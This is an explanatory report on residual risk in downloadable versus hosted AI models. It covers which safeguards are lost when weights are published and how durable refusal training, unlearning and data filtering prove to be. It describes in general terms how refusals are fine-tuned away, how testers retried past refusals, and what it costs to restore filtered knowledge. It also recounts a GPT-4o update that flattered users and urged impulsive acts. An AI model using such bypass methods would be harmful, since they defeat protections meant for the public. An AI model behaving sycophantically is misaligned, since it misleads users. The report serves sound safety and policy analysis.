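# Residual risk in downloadable AI models and hosted AI deployments

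## What is residual risk, and how does a model differ from a system?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The term comes from product safety. Applying it to artificial intelligence (AI) is more complicated because the company that trains a model may not be the one that applies the safeguards, or may lose the power to keep them in place. In a hosted deployment, a company runs a model on its own servers and lets people reach it through a website or an app. A company can instead publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can copy it, run it on their own hardware and change it. Such a model is called downloadable, or open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says that open-weight models differ from others because users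 can remove the safeguards more easily and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. It is harder to determine how much extra risk follows, and people often confuse the question by treating a model, a product built on the model and the way the model was released as one thing.

### Hazard, harm and risk

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define the basic terms in Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which is written for people who draft safety standards. In the guide, a hazard is a "potential source of harm", and harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A model's ability to write working attack code is therefore a hazard, but it causes no harm while the model is unused. Harm occurs only if someone with a motive obtains the model and finds a vulnerable target, and the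 defenders react too late. Guide 51 similarly divides the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage.

The guide leaves open how to combine probability and severity. The simplest way is to multiply them for each harmful outcome and add up the results:

Risk before safeguards = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

Here *i* runs over the harmful outcomes, pᵢ is the likelihood of each over some period, and sᵢ is its severity on a common scale. Safeguards change the likelihoods, the severities or both, and residual risk is the same sum with the new values:

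Residual risk = Σ pᵢ′ × sᵢ′

Suppose a model could lead to two outcomes in a given year. One is a fraud campaign, with a likelihood of 50% and a severity of 2, and the other is an attack that shuts down a hospital network, with a likelihood of 1% and a severity of 300. Multiplying each likelihood by its severity gives a total risk of 1 + 3 = 4. If a filter stops nine in ten fraud campaigns but only one in three hospital attacks, because the hospital attackers try harder to get around it, the residual risk is 0.1 + 2 = 2.1. The filter blocks most misuse but removes slightly less than half the risk, so a count of blocked requests is a poor measure of residual risk.

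Nobody has figures this good for real models. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms are scarce for most risks. The formula is mainly useful for keeping track of what safeguards do, since anyone who uses it to praise a safeguard has to say which likelihood or severity the safeguard changes.

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a standard for organisations of every kind, defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. The objectives are the organisation's own, so a developer could manage risk well in this sense, keeping its revenue and reputation intact, while its model harmed strangers. Guide 51's definition is better suited to comparing downloadable and hosted models, since much of the harm at issue falls on outsiders. The ISO standard also cautions that controls, its word for safeguards,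 may not have the effect that people intend or assume. An estimate of residual risk that assumes every safeguard works as intended will be too low.

According to Guide 51, every product carries some residual risk, and safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where the tolerable level depends on the current values of society. An objection to a release or a hosted service therefore has to be about how much risk remains and who has agreed to bear it, not just the fact that some remains. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, in the copy at Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, also uses the term, and distinguishes the residual risk attached to each hazard from the overall residual risk. Residual risk differs from marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. A model can have a high residual risk but a low marginal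 risk.

### What is inside the weights and what is outside

Current general-purpose models are neural networks, in which layers of simple units pass signals to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights over a huge number of examples. The trained model is a file containing these weights. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has about 117 billion parameters (the learned numbers, nearly all of them weights) in a 60.8-gibibyte file and runs on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have.

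Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. A hospital might do this to get better medical notes, or a community to make a model work in a minority language. Developers also use it to shape behaviour, as in refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Because this training changes the weights, every copy of the model includes the refusals. But anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again to remove them.

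A classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. Because it is not part of the main model's weights, people who download those weights do not get the classifier, and even if they get it separately, they can choose not to run it.

Guide 51 ranks inherently safe design first among safety measures, followed by guards and protective devices, then information for users. This is because built-in measures tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail or be defeated and users can ignore instructions. Much of this applies to AI. A classifier resembles a guard, and a usage policy is information for users. The closest equivalent to inherently safe design is perhaps keeping dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss with texts on hazardous biology. Refusal training doesn't fit the ranking well, because it is built in but a user with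 the weights can train it out again. The ranking seems to depend on the owner being unable to rebuild the product easily, which isn't true of a downloadable model.

### A model is one component of a system

An AI system is a model together with everything that makes it usable, including an interface, instructions from the operator, tools, permissions and safeguards. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. EU law makes a similar distinction. Under recital 97 of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and become systems only when further components, such as a user interface, are added.

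In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms and 43 of a model, many of which were unclear about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose that a model is its trained parameters and architecture (the plan by which the parameters connect), and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, refusal training is part of the model, and a classifier is part of the system around it.

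This matters for residual risk because a hazard can originate in either the model or the system, and fixing one may leave the other unchanged. The same paper describes two legal cases that show this. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the application had drawn out the behaviour. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, then allowed the service back once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the disclosures changed the service, but the data may have stayed embedded in the model.

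For this reason, safety engineers tend to assess systems. The central tool in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, maintained from early development until the system's retirement. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022), an early application of hazard analysis to a language model, also depends on context. It examines Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, on the assumption that people would reach it through a system such as GitHub's Copilot assistant or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the provider's servers. If OpenAI had then published Codex's weights, that assumption would have failed, and someone would have had to redo the analysis.

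OpenAI published a "system card" for GPT-5, but for gpt-oss, released the same year, it published a "model card, rather than a system card". It explained that the gpt-oss models would be used in many different systems, built and maintained by other people who would make their own decisions about safety. In some contexts, OpenAI added, those people would need extra safeguards to match the system-level protections in its own products. It also conceded that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access.

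The titles are weak evidence because companies use them inconsistently. Google also calls its document for Gemini 3 Pro a model card, even though Google hosts the model. OpenAI's reasoning is more informative. A developer can measure how its model behaves as shipped and can try to find out how harmful a modified version could be, but it cannot measure the residual risk of systems that outsiders have yet to build.

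### Who holds the weights and who guards the system

Whether a model is downloadable or hosted does not determine whether it has safeguards. Anyone can run a downloadable model on a server, add filters and monitoring, and offer it as a service. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) observes that an API can serve an open-weight or a closed-weight model, and that in either case its operator can monitor use, limit the rate of requests and block users. Many people use such services because of the cost of running a large model themselves. The paper estimates that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end processors, with the chips alone costing around $200,000.

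Hosted systems can have poor or negligible safeguards. Solaiman and colleagues describe image generators with simple interfaces that people, including minors, have used to make sexual images of others without consent. Ease of use matters here as much as the availability of the weights. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) contrasts open-weight models that most people lack the hardware or skill to run with closed models that anyone can use through a chat window, and mentions that the man behind the Cybertruck bombing of January 2025 had used ChatGPT. The example is evidence that closed models are widely accessible, but it does not establish that ChatGPT's answers made the attack possible or that a downloadable model would have refused.

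The separation has a limit, though, and it comes from what one chooses to count. The residual risk of a single service depends on that service's safeguards. The residual risk of a release is the sum over every system that people build from the weights:

Residual risk of a release = Σ Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the residual risk of system *j*. A bank that runs a downloadable model behind strict controls keeps its own term in the sum small and does nothing to the others. With a model that exists only on its provider's servers, the provider's own services and those of its customers make up the whole list, unless someone steals the weights. Nor do users spread themselves at random across the list. Most have no reason to seek out an unguarded copy, and those who do will include the people whom the safeguards were meant to stop. This is why "the model can be hosted safely" and "releasing the model is safe"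 are different claims, and evidence for the first does not settle the second.

### Degrees of openness

News reports and company announcements often call downloadable models "open source" when most are only open-weight. As Bengio and colleagues use the terms, an open-weight model has public weights, while an open-source model also comes with components such as its code, training data and documentation, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it. People still disagree about which components an open-source model must include. Meta's Llama models do not qualify because their licence restricts users and Meta has not published the training code. The gpt-oss models have a permissive licence, but, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out, OpenAI describes their training data only as trillions of tokens (fragments of text) with an emphasis on science, coding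 and general knowledge.

The weights matter most for residual risk because people need them to run and alter the model outside the developer's control. The other components have mixed effects. Training data helps outsiders look for flaws, and training code helps them build their own copy, whether for beneficial or harmful uses.

The idea that release is a matter of degree owes much to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which arranged releases from 2018 to 2022 in six levels. Solaiman argued that as a system becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study it better, but the risks become harder for its developer to control.

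| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access, and sometimes no news that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a period | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months of 2019 |
| Hosted | An interface to a model on the provider's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | A channel for software to query the model, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
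| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components such as training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All components | BigScience's BLOOM |

The levels do not follow a strict order. Staged release describes the timing of access more than the kind of access, and GPT-2, which was released in stages, ended up as a downloadable model. Gating, which means choosing who may have access, applies at several levels, and Solaiman considers it unreliable for downloads because recipients can pass the files on. Classifications also differ. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven steps and place BLOOM one step below fully open because its licence forbids certain uses.

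That disagreement has little bearing on misuse, since a licence mostly restrains people who intend to obey it. The difference between API access and download matters much more. With an API, even one that permits fine-tuning, requests pass through the provider's servers, where the provider can track them and enforce limits. Once users download a model, their requests no longer have to pass through those servers, and Solaiman notes that users can then more easily weaken or disable controls such as content filters.

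## Which safeguards are lost when a model can be downloaded?

A company that runs a model on its own servers controls access to it, and most of its safeguards depend on that control. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sorts safeguards into three groups: those inside the model, software around the model, and procedures such as checking who the users are. When a model is downloaded, the safeguards inside it come with the weights, but the surrounding software does not. Procedures work only if somebody has the power to enforce them.

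### Safeguard by safeguard

In this comparison, a safeguard binds users if they cannot simply decline it. The provider is the company that runs a hosted service. The last column applies to people who run their own copy of a model. People who use a downloadable model through another company's service are still subject to any controls that company applies.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Who operates it | Does it bind people who run their own copy? |
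|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | At sign-up, before any request | Provider | No. A download site can ask for identity, but recipients can pass the files on |
| Fixed instructions | In text that the model receives ahead of the user's message | Provider, or a customer building an app | No. Whoever runs the model writes them |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Between the user and the model | Provider | No. Users can choose not to run them |
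| Usage monitoring | In records on the provider's servers | Provider | No. The requests never reach those servers |
| Rate limits | At the entry point to the service | Provider | No. Only hardware and cost limit the pace |
| Account bans | In the account system | Provider | No. Running the model takes no account |
| Content marking | Mostly in the software that produces the answer | Provider | Rarely. Users can switch it off or train it out |
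| Repair | On the provider's servers | Provider | Only if they install the new version |
| Withdrawal | On the provider's servers | Provider | No. Removing the download page only slows the spread |
| Refusal training (for comparison) | In the weights | Nobody, once training ends | Only until someone removes it |

Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer", let a provider reserve risky features for people whose names and purposes it knows. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these checks, monitoring for misuse and enforcing a usage policy all rely on an API that the developer controls.

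Fixed instructions, often called a system prompt, tell a model how to behave in a particular product. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to rank instructions by source, with the system message first, then the app developer's message, then the user's. In a hosted product, the companies involved write the system and developer messages. On a home computer, the user can write all three and give their own instructions the highest priority, so the training no longer protects anyone from the user, even though it still works as OpenAI designed it.

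Monitoring, rate limits and bans work best together. Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single request shows, such as a customer asking for the parts of an attack tool in separate conversations. A rate limit gives the provider time to notice, and a ban stops the customer from using that account. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) includes rate limits, access controls and monitoring among the measures that users bypass when they run a large language model (LLM) independently.

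Without a rate limit, the price of computing is the main thing that still limits use, and it can be low. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that one long run through a simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's downloadable V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Both figures use the developers' advertised prices, so the cost on private hardware would differ.

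The loss is less clear-cut for content marking. A provider can label a file or add a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. Bengio and colleagues describe text watermarks as slight biases in word choice and image watermarks as subtle patterns across the pixels. People can remove these marks even from a hosted model's output, but the marks are still useful, as fingerprints are even though they can be wiped off. Output from a local copy may never have had a mark. De Gregorio therefore argues that any legal duty to watermark suits the company running a system better than the developer of a model.

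When somebody finds a fault in a hosted model, the host can give every user a corrected version at once, but the developer of a downloadable model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but they add that motivated people can still get a copy if someone has saved the model or posted it elsewhere.

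*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) takes an existing framework for managing AI risk and identifies the steps that fail when a developer no longer controls deployment. For models of intermediate risk, the older framework relied on identity checks, limits on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where customers use the model. Tse and colleagues conclude that none of these works unless the developer controls how users reach the model, and publishing the weights gives up that control. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, worked on the paper with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Z.AI publishes weights itself, so it has little reason to exaggerate the loss.

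### Three causes of the loss

The safeguards in the table depend on three kinds of control that a provider has and a developer gives up by publishing weights. Filters and refusals work only if users cannot alter them. Monitoring works only if the provider can see requests. Repair and withdrawal work only if the provider controls every copy in use. Casper and colleagues identify the same three causes, writing that open-weight models can be "modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly".

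Some safeguards fail for more than one of these reasons. A ban, for example, requires a provider that can both see the abuse and cut off access. If a developer somehow learned who was misusing a downloaded model, it could report that person to the police but could not take the model away.

**Users can modify the model.** With the weights, a user can fine-tune away the model's refusals or edit them out more directly. Users can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can have this effect, so a hospital that adapts a model for medical notes could make it less safe without knowing it. Some providers of hosted models also sell fine-tuning through an API, and customers have used it to override safeguards, but the provider can inspect the training data, test the modified model and refuse to run it.

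**Users can run the model unobserved.** De Gregorio notes that tracing an attack to a particular open-weight model is hard, since the user can disable watermarks and the developer has no record of the activity. This privacy is also one of the main reasons law-abiding users choose these models. A hospital or law firm can process confidential files without sending them to anyone, which the UK AI Security Institute lists among the benefits of open weights.

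**Developers cannot recall published weights, because users have their own copies.** A developer that hosts a model can still publish its weights later, so only waiting keeps both options open. Developers that favour open weights also accept that release is irreversible. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, says so while calling safe open-weight models public goods. Permanence also benefits businesses and research groups that build on a downloaded model, because no provider can change or retire it. Customers of hosted models have no such guarantee.

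These losses also make each other worse. Developers cannot see how people use a downloaded model, and they cannot recall it. If they could only see its use, they could still warn likely victims, and if they could only recall it, they could still act on reports from outsiders. Because copies spread, one skilled person can remove the model's refusals and share the result with people who could not have removed them themselves.

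### Why lost visibility makes risk harder to estimate

Residual risk depends on how likely each harmful outcome is after safeguards, and a hosted provider can measure part of that directly. Suppose a provider picks 10,000 conversations at random and finds that the model gave harmful help in 20 of them. The estimated rate is 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12% to 0.31%. If the provider then adds a classifier, it can sample again to see whether the rate falls.

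Nobody can draw a representative sample of the requests people make to a downloaded model. The developer doesn't know how many requests people make, how many of those are harmful, or how many people still use the original version. Download counts help little, since one download can lead to thousands of copies and an automated system may fetch the same file repeatedly. A lack of reported harm is also weak evidence, because it could mean that little harm occurred or that nobody connected the harm to the model.

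*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains that testing before release cannot fill the gap because models do not always behave in real use as they did in tests. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It concludes that measurement after deployment is necessary to find out whether risks materialise. One workshop participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

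Hosted providers do not see everything either. Rao and colleagues note that a developer may not know how its model is used inside another company's product unless that company shares the information, which privacy law can prevent. Even a complete record of a conversation may not reveal what the user intended. The hypothetical provider above has measured only the harm its reviewers could recognise.

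Tse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that once a developer publishes the weights, safety training is the only safeguard it can rely on, so the residual risk depends mostly on how well the refusals hold up when other people train the model further. Since nobody can predict this well, estimates for open-weight models "carry wider uncertainty" than estimates for models behind a controlled API, and they want developers to report that uncertainty. They suggest some indirect evidence, such as abuse of similar hosted models, checks on modified copies that people post publicly, and shared incident reports. This evidence can show what kinds of misuse occur, but not how often.

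When uncertainty is wider, the true risk could as easily be low as high. This uncertainty matters more for a downloadable model because the developer must decide using the first estimate, whereas a hosted provider that misjudges the risk can tighten its controls when better figures arrive.

### How much layered safeguards contribute

Providers of hosted models usually combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. A worked example shows how much protection disappears with the outer layers. All the figures are invented. Suppose that refusal training fails to stop 50% of harmful requests, a classifier fails to stop 10%, and account enforcement, meaning monitoring and bans, fails to stop 20%. If the failures are independent, so that getting past one layer makes a request no more likely to get past another, the share that gets through all three is:

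0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%

Now suppose someone downloads the same model and runs it. The classifier and account enforcement no longer apply, so 50% of harmful requests get through. If the user also removes the model's refusals, 100% get through. The model's abilities are the same in each case.

It is probably too optimistic to assume that the safeguards fail independently. A request that looks like routine security work might get past both the refusal training and the classifier, particularly if their developers trained them on similar examples, and a person skilled enough to write it may also know how to avoid a ban. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 harmful requests come from skilled attackers. For this group, the refusals fail 95% of the time, the classifier 60% and account enforcement 80%. For everyone else, the failure rates are 45%, about 4.4% and about 13.3%. The overall failure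 rates are still 50%, 10% and 20%, and the safeguards still fail independently within each group. But about 46 requests from skilled attackers and 2 from everyone else now get through, or 4.8% of the total, compared with 1% if the failures were independent across all requests.

In the worst case, every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the other two layers, so 10% get through. The share cannot be higher, because every request that gets through must also pass the strictest layer.

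| Situation | Independent failures | Skilled minority | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with all three layers | 1% | 4.8% | 10% |
| Downloaded, with refusals intact | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Downloaded, with refusals removed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the safeguards' failures are correlated, more requests succeed against the hosted model, while the figures for the downloaded model stay the same. Removing every layer multiplies the number of successful requests by 100 if the layers fail independently, but by only 10 if their failures overlap completely. Multiplying the layers' failure rates together without checking for overlap therefore exaggerates the protection that hosting gives. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made models harder to attack, but that attempts to get around the safeguards still succeed at a high rate.

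The example also suggests that people who aren't skilled attackers gain the most from a download. Skilled attackers already get 46% of their requests past the hosted safeguards, so removing every layer roughly doubles their success. Everyone else's success rate rises from about 0.3% to 45% if the model's refusals are intact, and to 100% if they can find a copy with the refusals removed. This assumes that they own or can rent the hardware to run the model, which many people can't do for the largest models.

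If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, a user who tries five times has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. When the UK AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on cybersecurity tasks, the model occasionally refused, mainly when asked to take software apart to see how it worked. The testers got past these refusals just by trying again a few times. On a hosted service, monitoring can detect repeated attempts, so it helps protect the model's refusals as well as being a safeguard in its own right.

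These are percentages of requests, not of harm. The total number of harmful requests could also change after a release, because people may never make such requests when they know a provider is watching.

### A model that OpenAI could take back

In April 2025, OpenAI used several of these safeguards after an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback for two days and concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for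 everyone, which took about 24 hours.

Testing before launch had failed to stop the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It later suspected that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped to weaken the signal that limited sycophancy. Monitoring, fixed instructions and withdrawal made up for the mistake in the tests, but only after the public had used the update for several days. OpenAI does not estimate how much harm occurred in that time.

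Casper and colleagues contrast this episode with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models that OpenAI released for download that August. When they wrote, it had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. They do not report a fault in it that called for a recall. If OpenAI had found one, it could have published corrected weights, recommended a different system prompt and asked websites to remove the old files. Companies running gpt-oss as a service could have replaced it for their own customers, but no one could have changed the copies on other people's machines.

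Sycophancy would have been especially hard to fix this way, because a voluntary fix works best when users dislike the fault, as they might if a model kept crashing. People who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o seemed to enjoy it, so many might have kept it. People who download a model because it answers dangerous questions might also keep the unfixed version.

### What remains after release

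A developer's choices during training still matter, because every copy starts from the same weights. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered the training data with tools it had built for GPT-4o. Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the strongest protections available, since a user cannot switch on an ability the model never learned. But a user can supply the missing information in a request or connect the model to a search tool, and experiments give mixed results on how durable protections in the weights are.

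Documentation helps people who want to use a model safely. A hospital or software company can learn from a good model card what the developer tested, where the model failed and which protections to add. Outside researchers can also use the card as a starting point for finding problems the developer missed. Documentation does nothing to stop someone who intends harm, except perhaps by prompting others to prepare.

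Licences mostly restrain people who intend to obey them, and even that effect can weaken as a model spreads. OpenAI published a usage policy alongside the gpt-oss licence, but Tse and colleagues report that modified copies posted online do not reliably keep a model's original restrictions.

Downstream operators, the companies and institutions that run the model for others, can rebuild most of the lost safeguards. In the worked example, an operator whose classifier and account enforcement worked as well as the original provider's would bring the figure for its own customers back to 1%. Developers can help by publishing a classifier with the weights, as some do. The UK AI Security Institute considers these additions useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, even though anyone running the model privately can disable them. Operators also have reasons to keep them on, including the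 law and their customers' wishes.

A developer can also limit the damage before publishing the weights, by widening access in stages or keeping a high-risk model hosted. The institute's researchers rated the available methods for open-weight models and judged filtering the training data, which reduces the risk, and auditing the model with full access to its weights to be among the most important. In such an audit, testers try to modify the model as an attacker would, so that the developer knows more about the risk before deciding whether to release it. The researchers called their ratings best guesses that further work could change.

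## Can protection be built into the weights so that it lasts?

A developer can protect a downloadable model by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it. Experiments suggest that restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals, but it can still be easy for someone who has the right data. Some abilities are also much harder to leave out than others.

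### Refusing and not knowing

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict billions or trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes later, uses far fewer examples, and changes how the model answers a question about, say, making a virus more infectious. But what the model learned about viruses stays in the weights, so anyone who wants the answer back only has to change how the model responds.

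If the model never learned the facts, somebody has to teach it those facts. That takes texts containing them, more computing, and enough expertise to judge whether the new answers are right.

The drawback of leaving knowledge out is that developers have to choose what to omit before pretraining starts. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the choice was poor, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

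### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning is meant to avoid that expense by removing knowledge from a finished model. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal response to text on the unwanted subject while trying to keep its response to other text the same.

The results tend not to last. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared RMU with filtering the training data, using small models with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology text brought an RMU model back to the level of an untreated one, while a filtered model needed between 85 and 92 million, depending on how much data the researchers had removed.

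In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make protection added after pretraining last longer. Their method simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that such attacks make less progress. They used it to restrict models' knowledge about weapons and to keep models refusing harmful requests, and called it "the first method robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider".

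*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024), by Xiangyu Qi, Nicholas Carlini, Peter Henderson and others, re-evaluated the method from Tamirisa's team and found that such protection can look more durable than it is. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises this work and a separate evaluation by Che and colleagues as showing that the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

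This problem applies to every claim that protection built into the weights will last. Defenders can test only the attacks they think of, and with limited effort, while an attacker needs just one that works. Passing shows only that a model withstood the attacks tested. O'Brien and colleagues describe their own test results as a lower bound on how badly a model could behave.

### Leaving the knowledge out: *Deep Ignorance*

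O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether filtering training data could keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. Their filter first searched each document for key terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. A classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The filter used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

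They tried two versions. The stronger one skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weaker one did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. Both versions removed a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues put the precision of the filtering at 44%, meaning that fewer than half of the flagged documents were about the unwanted subject.

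The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models had as much training text as the unfiltered one, so any difference between them had to come from the content.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that cover knowledge close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, with 1,076 questions, that did not show the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no clear loss.

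The researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens about the missing subject, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected only after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly eroded the protection added after pretraining but had no effect on the filtered models.

Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt, because a filtered model lacks certain facts but can still read and reason. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. With the summary, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model.

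Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made it harder for the models to use the supplied text. But all the defences failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a document could also read it without a model's help. This is reassuring if the document states the answer plainly, but less so if a novice needs help understanding it or connecting it with other documents.

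### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The 300 million tokens of fine-tuning that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood are only about 0.06% of the amount of text they were pretrained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a full run takes close to ten hours on one high-end processor and costs about $50.

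The data may be the greater obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, although their contents are fairly harmless. A collection of dangerous material would probably need rarer expertise, and assembling it would carry legal and physical risks. If so, the protection comes mostly from the scarcity of good data and will be weak wherever the data are easy to find.

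Maiwald and colleagues tested such a case with protein language models, which biologists use to predict the effects of mutations. These models learn patterns in proteins' amino acid sequences, much as other language models learn patterns in text. Developers often leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Leaving them out made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but barely changed their performance on other proteins.

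Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance at every model size. Recovery was most expensive for the largest model, at $47 to $79 of computing. The missing sequences were still in the public database that the researchers had filtered, so nobody had to create or buy data.

The filter also affected some virus families more than others. In the largest model, it mainly worsened predictions about mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and barely changed predictions for the family that includes influenza. An average score across all viruses would have hidden this difference, which is a reason to check a filter against the specific hazard it is meant to reduce.

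### Why filtering can do less in commercial models

Two results from AI companies are less encouraging than *Deep Ignorance*. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The filtered model's score on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores for other abilities did not drop significantly. The team did not test whether the effect would survive fine-tuning.

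The other result, reported by Casper and colleagues, is that Wallace and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, found OpenAI's filtering for the model ineffective.

One possible explanation is how much each developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues discarded about one document in twelve, accepting that many of those were harmless. A company that wants a good assistant for biologists and doctors has a reason to remove less. Casper and colleagues conclude from several experiments that removing a whole field of science gives durable protection, while removing a narrow topic within it does not. The missing details may be easier to infer, or to teach again, when the model has been trained on the rest of the field.

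Identifying the right documents is also difficult. When Chen and colleagues added a second classifier that had performed best on artificial examples, the filtered model's score on the weapons questions rose slightly. Tse and colleagues write that researchers have not established which training texts produce which abilities. A model might learn something dangerous from a set of documents that are each harmless on their own.

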